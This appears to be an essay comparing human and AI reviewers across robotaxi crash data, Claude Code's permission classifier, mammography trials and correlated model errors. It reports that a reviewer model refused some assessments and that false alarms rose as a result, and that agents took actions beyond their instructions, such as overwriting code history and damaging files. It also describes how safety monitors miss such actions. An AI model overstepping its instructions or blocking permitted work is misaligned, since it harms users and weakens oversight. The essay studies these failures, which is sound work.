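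Part of the injury reduction in the IIHS comparison may come from where the cars drive. Nearly half of Waymo's police-reportable crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 percent of the human drivers' crashes. Slow city streets have more pedestrians and junctions, but crashes on fast roads involve harder impacts. The reduction also varied by city, from 76 percent in Phoenix to 35 percent in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven little, its rate was 3 percent higher than the human rate.

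Empty cars explain another part of the gain, because they have nobody inside to injure. Nobody was in the Waymo vehicle in 31 of the 64 crashes, and 25 of those 31 caused only property damage, compared with 18 of the 33 crashes with people on board. But this can't account for most of the gain, because Waymo also reports 95 percent fewer crashes in which its own vehicle's airbags deployed, and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car.

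Empty journeys add traffic. Waymo argues that its service would have to increase total driving by more than 80 percent before it caused more crashes than it prevented. That figure is far too low if robotaxi miles replace human driving. With an injury crash rate 82 percent lower, robotaxis would have to drive about five and a half miles to produce as many injury crashes as one mile of human driving. But a passenger who would otherwise have taken a train replaces no human driving, so every extra mile adds some risk.

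All these figures compare Waymo with average human driving, which includes driving while drunk, tired or looking at a phone. That is the right comparison for a city that wants to know what happens when robotaxis replace ordinary traffic. A careful, sober person with a new car would gain less by switching, but nobody has good data on how much less, because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

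### Between one third and 94 percent

The measured reductions are well above the one-third forecast based on perfect sensing, but most fall short of the 94 percent implied by the human-error argument. The reduction in serious injuries matches that figure only by coincidence, since the 94 percent came from crashes in which about half the drivers were unhurt. The reductions of 68 percent in police-reportable crashes and 82 percent in airbag deployments are better comparisons because they cover crashes of roughly that kind.

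The remaining crashes show why the human-error share was such a poor guide to the safety gain from automation. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was not the main contributor in 54 of its 64 crashes, and it was standing still in 28 of them. In 13 of the 15 two-vehicle rear-end crashes, another driver ran into the Waymo. An investigator who had to name one critical reason for each of the 64 crashes would probably name a human driver in most cases. The human-error share could therefore be almost as high after automation as before, even though the crash rate had fallen by two thirds.

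Waymo's breakdown by type of crash fits this explanation. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues introduced it at 56.7 million miles in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, and the company has updated it since. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, against 404 expected at human rates, and 2 single-vehicle injury crashes, against 72 expected. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, against 169 expected, which is only 48 percent fewer. A robotaxi can avoid running a red light or leaving the road, but it can't do much about a driver who fails to stop behind it.

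Replacing one of the two drivers in a collision removes only some of the errors that could cause it. If most cars drove like Waymo's, many of the remaining crashes should also disappear, so the reduction could grow as robotaxis spread. This forecast assumes that the cars do not create new problems for each other.

It also assumes that other companies' driverless cars are as good as Waymo's. Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate a crash rate for its competitors. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* covers every company that files reports with NHTSA, but it can compare only the mix of crash types, not how often they happen. Cruise, a former competitor, stopped driverless operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

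### Too few miles to compare deaths

Nobody can yet say from crash records how much Waymo reduces deaths. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over about 222 billion miles. At that rate, the 50 million miles Waymo's driverless cars had covered by the end of 2024 would produce about one involvement, so it means little that they had none. Even the 271.3 million miles they had covered by June 2026 would produce only about six.

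Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone, and it counts them among serious injuries. The 95 percent reduction in that combined category makes a reduction in deaths likely, but not necessarily by the same proportion.

The company has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced each human driver with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This is a reasonable way to study crashes that people have, but it can't reveal fatal crashes that only the software would have.

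### Faults that the whole fleet shares

Some of the failures that have led to recalls resemble human ones, since people also drive past stopped school buses and into floods. But a software release can give many cars the same fault on the same day, which has never happened to a population of human drivers. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, the affected software began with the release of 20 August 2025 and ended with that of 5 November.

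Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo updated its software on 17 November and believed its cars now handled school buses better than people do. But the Austin school district told NHTSA of five more incidents that month, after Waymo had said it had made updates to fix the problem. The recall in December covered 3,067 vehicles, and Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions. The NTSB is investigating incidents in Austin, including one in January 2026. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into whether the recall had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* says that most of the reported incidents came after the fix.

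On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road, detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. Better sensors would not have helped, because the fault was in how the software responded to the water it had detected. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles.

Construction zones provide the clearest case of one fault appearing in many cars at once. On 19 April 2026, five Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing freeway ramps and into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes with construction under way. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software may have failed to recognise the zone or wrongly prioritised avoiding another hazard on the freeway. Waymo had updated all its driverless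 vehicles by 29 June.

In November, California barred the cars from its freeways, and within days Waymo filed two more recalls (Sinkewicz 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). One again concerned closed freeway lanes, so the June update had apparently not fixed every version of the problem. The other concerned places where people direct traffic by hand. Waymo's cars had failed to stay stopped for police officers' hand signals, and the recalls covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

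Such faults spread because the cars run the same software. In its NHTSA recall reports for both the floods and the construction zones, Waymo put the share of the vehicles with the defect at 100 percent. Suppose 4,000 human drivers pass a confusing new road layout, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of entering the closed lane. About 4 of them will enter it. Suppose instead that 4,000 robotaxis pass it, and there is a one in 1,000 chance that their shared software misreads the layout and sends every car into the lane. The average is still 4, but usually no car makes the mistake, and occasionally all 4,000 do unless someone stops them. An average crash rate doesn't distinguish between these situations.

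Shared software also makes repairs much faster. On the day of the flood, Waymo restricted driving at times and in places where faster roads had a high risk of flooding, and the restriction reached every affected car. No road-safety campaign can change every human driver's behaviour that quickly. But the school bus case shows that a company can distribute a repair everywhere before it knows whether the repair works.

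Most of these faults barely show up in Waymo's crash comparison. It counts collisions, so a car that passes a school bus without hitting a child does not add to the total. It also leaves out freeways, where the cars entered the construction zones. And it pools every software release since the service began, so it cannot show how safe the latest release is. The measured reduction in injuries on city streets still holds, but it is not a complete account of what changed when the human driver was removed.

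### People as the backup

Before robotaxis could drive alone, companies tested them with a person in the driver's seat. The most notorious crash of that period, which killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, was close to what Bainbridge described. The Uber car's sensors first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, as she walked a bicycle across the road, but the software could not reliably identify her. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving and relied on the person behind the wheel to step in, but that person was looking at her phone.

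The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly and for not guarding against the complacency of watching a machine that usually works. The crash would be counted as human error, but Uber had given a person the monotonous job of waiting for a rare failure and had removed a safeguard that an ordinary Volvo driver would have had. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) warns of a similar danger in cars on sale today that steer and brake but require the driver to supervise.

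Waymo avoids that problem by having nobody at the wheel, but it still relies on people. When a car encounters an unusual situation, it can request a remote worker's help in understanding the scene. The company says this arrangement has helped it expand safely, so the measured safety gain comes from the software and its human support together.

Remote support can become a bottleneck when many cars need it simultaneously. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* includes a photograph of a Waymo car stopped on a San Francisco road during a power cut on 20 December 2025. Waymo later explained that its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go. With traffic lights out across much of the city, so many cars sent requests at once that some had to wait in the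 road for an answer.

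## Experiments that compare human and AI reviewers

A human driver and a robotaxi never meet exactly the same traffic, so judging Waymo's record means comparing averages over millions of miles. Reviewers are easier to compare, because a person and an AI system can judge the same case. Anthropic had both judge the same commands from its coding agent, Claude Code. Researchers in Sweden instead randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read with or without AI, then waited two years to see which cancers each method had missed.

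### One dangerous command per tester

For the Claude Code study, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work with the agent in a test environment and approve or refuse its commands. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous ran. The classifier judged the same commands.

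The testers stopped 143 of them (13.6 percent) and the classifier stopped 937 (89 percent). The classifier stopped 800 that a tester approved, and the testers stopped 6 that the classifier allowed. The other entries in the table follow by subtraction.

| | Classifier stopped it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 (new misses) | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 (removed misses) | 110 (shared misses) | 910 |
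| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Replacing the testers with the classifier reduces misses from 910 to 116. By the formula for a fixed set of cases, the replacement gain is (800 − 6)/910, or 87 percent, which is large. Testers also approved 110 of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, so it introduced only 6 new misses.

For the same reason, keeping the testers as well would have helped very little. If either reviewer could block a command, 110 would still get through (which may or may not be more overlap than chance would produce). A company would pay people to read every prompt and stop only 6 more of the 1,053 commands.

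The hazard flow would also have to grow to 7.8 times its size (910/116) before as many dangerous commands got through as under the testers. If it grew by 25 percent, in line with the extra pull requests that Anthropic reported, the gain would still be 84 percent. Some users may add far more work than that. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving company, who usually keeps three or four sessions running at once. Even if he had previously run only one, and dangerous commands grew fourfold, the gain would be 49 percent.

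The website Hyrax cites Anthropic's figure that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode, the setting that uses the classifier. This is larger than the 7.8 figure, but it measures something different. An agent that no longer stops to ask permission will go longer between interruptions even if it issues the same commands.

The study tested only dangerous commands, so it could not measure false alarms. A reviewer who refused everything would have scored 1,053 out of 1,053. A separate test makes it unlikely that the classifier did well by blocking indiscriminately. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that the version then in use blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions from the company's staff.

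### Why the testers approved so much

The testers stopped about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Critics of human review complain about this kind of fatigue, but it explains little of the gap between the testers and the classifier. Fresh testers still missed about 83 percent of the dangerous commands, so the classifier's gain over them would be about 87 percent, the same as its gain over the whole group.

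The test environment may have mattered more. The testers were not working in their own codebases, so a destructive command threatened nothing they cared about. Developers who could lose months of work might check commands more carefully.

There are signs that many users don't review every request closely. Anthropic found that users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents for approval but only 3 percent of requests to run a command. Users can reject a safe plan because they would rather do the job another way, so the 39 percent doesn't measure how often they catch unsafe plans. Still, it makes it hard to argue that users approve whatever appears on the screen. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar split in a survey of 203 developers. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61 percent often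 approved at least one type of action without close review.

Approval prompts may be part of the reason people review poorly. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files, points out that these prompts display a command but not its effect. A request to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains. A prompt that listed the files about to be deleted might make people better reviewers. The 87 percent gain would then shrink, because it is measured against people who read current prompts.

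For many users, though, the classifier replaces no reviewer. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and that 62 percent of users have at some point switched them off or told the tool to stop asking about shell commands. Compared with a user who approves everything, the classifier would have cut misses on the study's commands by 89 percent. User review contributed to 105 of the 290 file-damage reports, but in 80 of those the user had let the agent act without asking. Attributing the 105 to poor human review would therefore be wrong in most cases, because no review took place.

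### When the danger depends on what the user agreed to

Anthropic sells the classifier and ran the study, and the choice of commands affects both miss rates. These commands could be recognized as dangerous without context, but in ordinary work the same command can be fine or disastrous depending on what the user wanted.

Anthropic's March test included 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. The classifier missed 17 percent of them, about 9. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a request to clean up a pull request does not authorise the agent to overwrite the code's history.

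If people missed these actions as often as the testers missed the obvious ones, the gain would be 80 percent. Nobody measured how often people miss these actions, and these 52 would be a poor set to measure it on. They came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they include actions that a person had already caught and exclude any that nobody noticed. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. At the time, it wrote that for someone who checks every action carefully, the classifier is "arguably a regression". The miss rate was then 17 percent, so the classifier would be a regression for anyone who stops more than 83 percent of such actions. The testers stopped a far smaller share, even with easier commands.

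An independent test in November produced much worse results for the AI. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ran three coding agents on 128 maintenance tasks and recorded what each product's automated reviewer did. The tasks came from the benchmark in *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), which uses deliberately vague requests to stress-test Claude Code's classifier. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old files from a range of experiments but doesn't mention that it may delete only the user's own files.

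| Automated reviewer | Forbidden actions approved | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex (OpenAI) | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code (Alibaba) | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

None of the three was significantly more likely to block a forbidden action than a permitted one, because for 132 of the 143 forbidden actions, the rule that the agent broke appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. When Yang and colleagues added a statement of the limits to each request and resubmitted the same actions, Claude Code's miss rate fell from 67 to 8 percent and its false alarm rate from 42 to 2 percent. (The 67 percent comes from a repeat of the original test, since the classifier does not always return the same result.) Using a stronger model did not make up for the missing rule.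 With Claude Opus 5.5 as the reviewer, misses fell to 1 in 24, but only because the model refused to complete its detailed assessments and the product treats a refusal as a block. False alarms on another set of 224 permitted actions rose from 23 to 134.

Yang and colleagues had no human reviewers, so their results give no replacement gain. They do suggest that new misses could come from information the classifier lacks. A user knows which files are theirs and which colleague would object if a branch were deleted, while the classifier has only what someone has written down. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, had warned that the classifier might allow risky actions when the user's intent was ambiguous. The testers in the August study worked in an unfamiliar environment and had little private knowledge of this kind, so the study could hardly have detected its loss.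 Real users may not apply that knowledge while clicking through prompts. To match a classifier that misses 54 percent of such risky actions, they would have to stop 46 percent, more than three times the testers' rate.

In some kinds of review, people catch much that AI misses. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) compares comments on instruction files, which tell coding agents how to behave in a project. In 109 of the 139 cases where a person and an AI system reviewed the same AI-written file, the person raised a concern that the AI missed. People more often noticed omissions, while AI reviewers focused more on formatting. In a further test, three AI reviewers found between 1.3 and 3.9 percent of 1,912 concerns that people had raised.

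That test has the opposite bias to a vendor's test on past incidents. It includes only problems that human reviewers caught, so it counts the ones the AI would miss but not any the AI would catch that humans missed. No AI reviewer could have outscored the humans on it. Still, a team that replaced its reviewers with one of these systems would lose nearly all of the concerns they now raise, and the team could not tell this from a high score on dangerous commands.

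### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also studied real sessions from May to June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm meant damage at least as severe as deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

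The published figures are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic's announcement does not give the number of flagged sessions or the total number of sessions in either mode. The figures therefore don't show that auto mode cuts serious harm by 62 percent. In the following invented example, auto mode does better by the published measure and worse overall.

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
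| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Flagged sessions with serious harm | 63 | 72 |
| Share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Share of all sessions | 0.063% | 0.072% |

The two modes would have equal rates of detected harm per session if the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions 2.6 times as often. That could happen if those sessions run longer and so contain more actions that might trigger a flag. If the systems flagged auto mode sessions less often, the reduction per session would be larger than 62 percent. Any harm in unflagged sessions is missing from both figures.

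Users also chose their own mode. People who kept manual approval may have done so because they were working on live systems, where mistakes do more harm. The comparison therefore only weakly supports the controlled study, though their results agree in direction and the gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested.

### A randomised trial of mammography

In European breast cancer screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The Swedish trial, called MASAI, tested whether AI could take over part of that work. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the procedure in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. A commercial AI system gave each scan in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. For scores of 8 or more, the system also marked suspicious spots, which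 radiologists displayed only after viewing the unmarked scan. The AI therefore replaced the second reader on most scans and assisted the remaining radiologists.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports what the radiologists found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds the follow-up results. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screenings or within two years of the last one.

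| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of known cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44 percent less reading and found 29 percent more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. Among women with extremely dense breasts, whose scans are the hardest to read, screening found 71.1 percent of cancers with AI and 60 percent without it (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). Public bodies and a cancer charity funded the trial, not the maker of the software.

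The evidence on missed cancers is less decisive. There were 12 percent fewer interval cancers with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. The researchers had chosen the size of the trial to rule out an increase of more than 20 percent, in case reading with fewer radiologists proved dangerous, and the results narrowly ruled it out.

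Some of the 93 interval cancers in the comparison group were probably too small to see when the women were scanned, or not there yet. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which only 20 to 30 percent of interval cancers had looked highly suspicious on the previous scan. At that rate, a better reader might have caught about 19 to 28 of the 93. Forecasting from the human-error share would have predicted that AI would prevent all 93, because people had read every scan. A reduction of 11, if it is real, would be a good part of the 19 to 28.

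### Two ways to count the missed cancers

The last two rows of the table seem inconsistent. The share of known cancers that screening missed fell by about a quarter, from 26.2 to 19.5 percent, but the number of interval cancers fell by only 12 percent.

The two measures differ because the AI group had more known cancers in total, 420 compared with 355. Random assignment should have put about the same number of tumours in each group. Chance may account for some of the extra 65, and the rest are presumably cancers that would otherwise have come to light after the two years of follow-up, or never. Finding a tumour early can save a life, but finding one that would never have caused trouble, which doctors call overdiagnosis, leads to needless treatment.

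The details are fairly reassuring. Hernström and colleagues found that the additional invasive cancers were mainly small and had not reached the lymph nodes. Cancers still confined to the milk ducts or lobules rose from 45 to 68, but there was no increase in the lowest grade, the most likely to be harmless. Later screening rounds should show whether early detection prevented advanced cancers. Until then, the fall of 12 percent is the better estimate of the replacement gain, because it is based on cancers that surfaced despite screening, and extra detections cannot improve it just by raising the total number of cancers found.

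### What random assignment and follow-up add

Anthropic knew about the 110 shared misses because the study had planted every dangerous command. Researchers can't plant tumours in breast screening, so a cancer that both readers miss looks at first like a correct all-clear. A comparison that ends at screening can count only the cancers that at least one reader found. MASAI's researchers had to wait for the missed cancers to appear.

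Follow-up can also reveal cancers in old scans that both human readers and AI missed. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* describes a Danish study that ran an AI system on 272,008 stored mammograms and checked which women had a cancer diagnosis within 24 months. Double reading by people had found 73.9 percent of the cancers, almost the same as in the Swedish comparison group. This is a sound way to test a reader on a very large number of cases, but the AI read the scans too late to affect anyone's care. If it flagged a slow-growing tumour that the radiologists had missed, nobody called the woman back for a biopsy, and the flag counted as a false alarm unless the cancer was diagnosed within the 24 months.

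Studies of stored scans also cannot measure how radiologists behave when they see an AI score. Lång and colleagues designed MASAI expecting that readers would look harder at scans they knew were high-risk and would recall fewer women with low-risk scans. Reading alone might also make radiologists more careful, or more anxious. Detection with AI was 20 percent higher among the first 80,000 women and 29 percent higher over the whole trial, and Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have been learning to use the system. MASAI's results include all these effects, which a hospital also gets when it changes its procedure.

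Random assignment made the two groups comparable in other respects. A computer allocated each scan after the woman had left the machine, so nobody could send the easy cases to the AI. The radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's scans to read, but they knew which group it was. They were mostly experienced readers at a single centre using one AI product, so a clinic with junior staff might get different results.

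However, because no woman was in both groups, the trial measures only the net change in misses, not how many AI removed and how many it added. The 11 fewer interval cancers could equally mean that AI-supported reading caught 11 more tumours and missed none that two radiologists would have found, or that it caught 40 more and missed 29 that they would have found. Any new misses could include lobular cancers, which can be subtle on a mammogram. Screening found 31 of these with AI and 40 without, although chance could explain that difference.

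### People still read every scan

In MASAI, at least one radiologist read every scan, and people made every decision to recall a woman for more tests. The trial therefore does not show what would happen if a hospital removed its radiologists.

The radiologists often overruled the AI. The researchers had told them to recall women whose scans scored in roughly the top 1 percent for risk, except for obvious false alarms, but they recalled only 38.9 percent of these women. Lång and colleagues report that, among the first 80,000 women, the system put 490 scans from the AI group in this category. The radiologists recalled 189 of those women, of whom 136 had cancer. Recalling all 490 automatically would have added 301 women to the 861 whom the radiologists recalled in total. Some of the 301 may have had a cancer that the radiologists wrongly dismissed, but most were probably healthy.

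People contributed much less at the low end of the scale. Radiologists read 30,464 scans with scores of 1 to 7 and found 6 cancers, about one for every 5,000 scans. If the AI had cleared those scans alone, the radiologists' remaining workload would have fallen by another two-thirds, and screening would have missed at most 6 of the 244 cancers it found. A hospital system that wants to replace radiologists, as New York's does, could reasonably start with those scans. It would need a trial of its own first, because some of the 6 women may have come with a lump that a radiologist knew about but that wasn't in the software's data.

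Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, came closer to full replacement. The AI and two radiologists judged the same scans. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that AI with one radiologist found 4 percent more cancers than two radiologists did, while AI alone found 2 percent fewer, a difference that could be due to chance. But even when the AI read alone, the scans it flagged went to a meeting of two radiologists, according to Hernström and colleagues, so people still decided which ones to act on.

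## Measurements of errors that checkers share

In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, AI found more cancers with one radiologist than on its own. A second reader adds only the cancers it finds among the first reader's misses, which depends on which cases it misses as well as how many. A mediocre reviewer whose mistakes differ from its partner's can therefore add more than an excellent one that misses exactly the same cases as its partner.

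When one reviewer replaces another and nothing else can stop the harm, the errors they share don't change the safety gain, because those errors would occur under either reviewer. Shared errors do matter whenever another check remains, such as an automated filter, a colleague, or the agent's own refusal to do something dangerous.

### How much two checkers can overlap

Suppose two checkers have miss rates p1 and p2. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the share of harmful cases that both miss:

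missed by both = p1 × p2 + r × √(p1(1 − p1) × p2(1 − p2))

The product p1 × p2 is the overlap that chance alone would produce. The rest depends on r, the correlation between the two checkers' misses. If the misses are independent, r is zero. It is positive if the checkers tend to miss the same cases and negative if they tend to miss different ones. The square root converts r into a share of cases, because an event with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)).

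Even without knowing r, we can put limits on the overlap:

max(0, p1 + p2 − 1) ≤ missed by both ≤ min(p1, p2)

The number of cases that two checkers both miss cannot exceed the number that the better one misses. If their miss rates add up to more than 100 percent, they must miss some of the same cases.

Suppose a person misses 20 percent of harmful cases and an AI misses 30 percent. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.3 = 6 percent of cases. Depending on how their errors overlap, the share that both miss can range from 0, if each catches everything the other misses, to 20 percent, if the AI misses every case the person misses and so adds nothing. A moderate correlation of 0.3 between their errors gives 11.5 percent, nearly twice the figure for independent errors.

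*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) uses the same miss rates to defend imperfect AI. Researchers had judged AI models unsafe for laboratory work partly because none identified more than 70 percent of hazards. Radpour replies that a model with 70 percent accuracy, working alongside a person, could still cut the share of hazards that go unnoticed from 20 to 6 percent. The argument is sound if the errors are only weakly correlated, as Radpour says they must be, but Radpour got the 6 percent by multiplying two assumed miss rates, without using any measured correlation.

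Radpour also warns that errors become correlated when people defer to the AI. The pair's miss rate can then exceed the upper limit of 20 percent, because that limit assumes the person still misses only 20 percent. If the person copies the AI's verdicts, the pair will miss 30 percent, which is more than the person missed alone.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers faced this problem in the 1970s and 1980s. Some proposed having separate teams write the same program and combining the versions' outputs by vote, hoping that the teams would make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that determines from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification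 and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 test cases before entering the experiment.

Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a trusted program. Six versions never failed, and even the worst was right 99 percent of the time. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 of the cases, and eight failed together on two of them. If the versions had failed independently at the same rates, at least two would have failed together on only about 126 cases.

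Some of the shared faults came from the same gap in understanding. A program can test whether three points lie on a straight line by checking whether the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student remembered only one of these. Programs from different universities also failed together, so a shared teacher doesn't explain the joint failures.

Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped to invent the voting method, and several of his former students blamed the result on careless development. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answer that a NASA study also found that programs did not fail independently, even though its 20 programs were written by a method much closer to the one their critics recommended. They add that they never concluded that voting is useless. Voting reduced the average failure rate from about 700 cases per million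 for a single version to about 40 for a group of three. If the versions had failed independently, the rate would have been about 1 per million.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the trial cases. In a million tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with 115 expected. Most of the faulty programs contained the same geometrical mistake. They were supposed to compute the smallest circle that contains three points, but they computed the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger.

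Voting again reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Much of that gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for more than half of the individual failures. Voting could not remove the shared mistake, and the worst groups of three still failed 419 times.

### Do better models make more similar mistakes?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, when random choice would give 33 percent. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, they did so 42 percent of the time, when random choice would give 13 percent. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did accurate models from different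 companies.

These percentages cannot go directly into the formula, because they measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, while r measures how often they are wrong on the same questions. A reviewer that can only approve or block can be wrong about a harmful case only by approving it, so two such reviewers always give the same answer when both are wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure closer to r. Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time will agree often even if their errors are unrelated, because both are usually right. The measure therefore subtracts the agreement expected by chance and divides by the most that could remain:

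similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With yes-or-no answers, the two models would agree by chance on 82 percent of questions (81 percent where both are right and 1 percent where both are wrong). If they agree on 91 percent, their similarity is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. For two models with equal error rates, this equals r. The full version also accounts for which wrong answer each model prefers and how strongly.

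Across 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that similarity rises with accuracy, even between models from different developers. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty does not explain much of the trend. Mislabelled questions might explain some of it, since two very accurate models will both be marked wrong when the answer key is wrong.

Pairs of checkers can get safer even as the correlation between their errors rises. Suppose two early models each miss 30 percent of harmful cases, with a correlation of 0.2 between their misses. Then 13.2 percent of harmful cases get past both models. If two later models each miss 10 percent, with a correlation of 0.5, only 5.5 percent get past both. The later pair is much safer, but the second opinion adds less, because it catches 45 percent of the first model's misses instead of 56 percent. People who rely on the pair may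 also trust agreement between the models more than they should.

Adding more models brings little relief. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, taking the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

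effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average r)

With k = 9 models, the result is 2.2, and adding more models with the same correlation could not raise it above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Their majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8 percent of the time. On legal questions, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a vote of 15 models was 84.3 percent accurate, while the best of them was 90.5 percent accurate.

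### Why accuracy mattered more than diversity

A common way to reduce shared errors is to pair models from different families, such as Llama and Qwen. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 models from five families, on five datasets of true and false claims. They counted how often two models both accepted a false claim. They call this false agreement, and it corresponds to a shared miss. For most of the analysis, they read each model's verdict from its internal activity with a probe, a simple classifier trained to separate true claims from false ones. They used mass-mean probes, which compare the activity with the averages for true and false claims, and logistic probes, which fit a dividing line between the two kinds of claim.

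| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean probes: error correlation | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Mass-mean probes: false agreement | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic probes: error correlation | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Logistic probes: false agreement | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Pairing models from different families made their errors less correlated with both types of probe, but it hardly changed how many false claims got past both models. With logistic probes, the number rose slightly. The rise came from two models that were less accurate than average and appeared only in mixed pairs, because each was the only model in its family. When Gorbett and colleagues left them out, false agreement with logistic probes was 8.4 percent for both mixed and same-family pairs.

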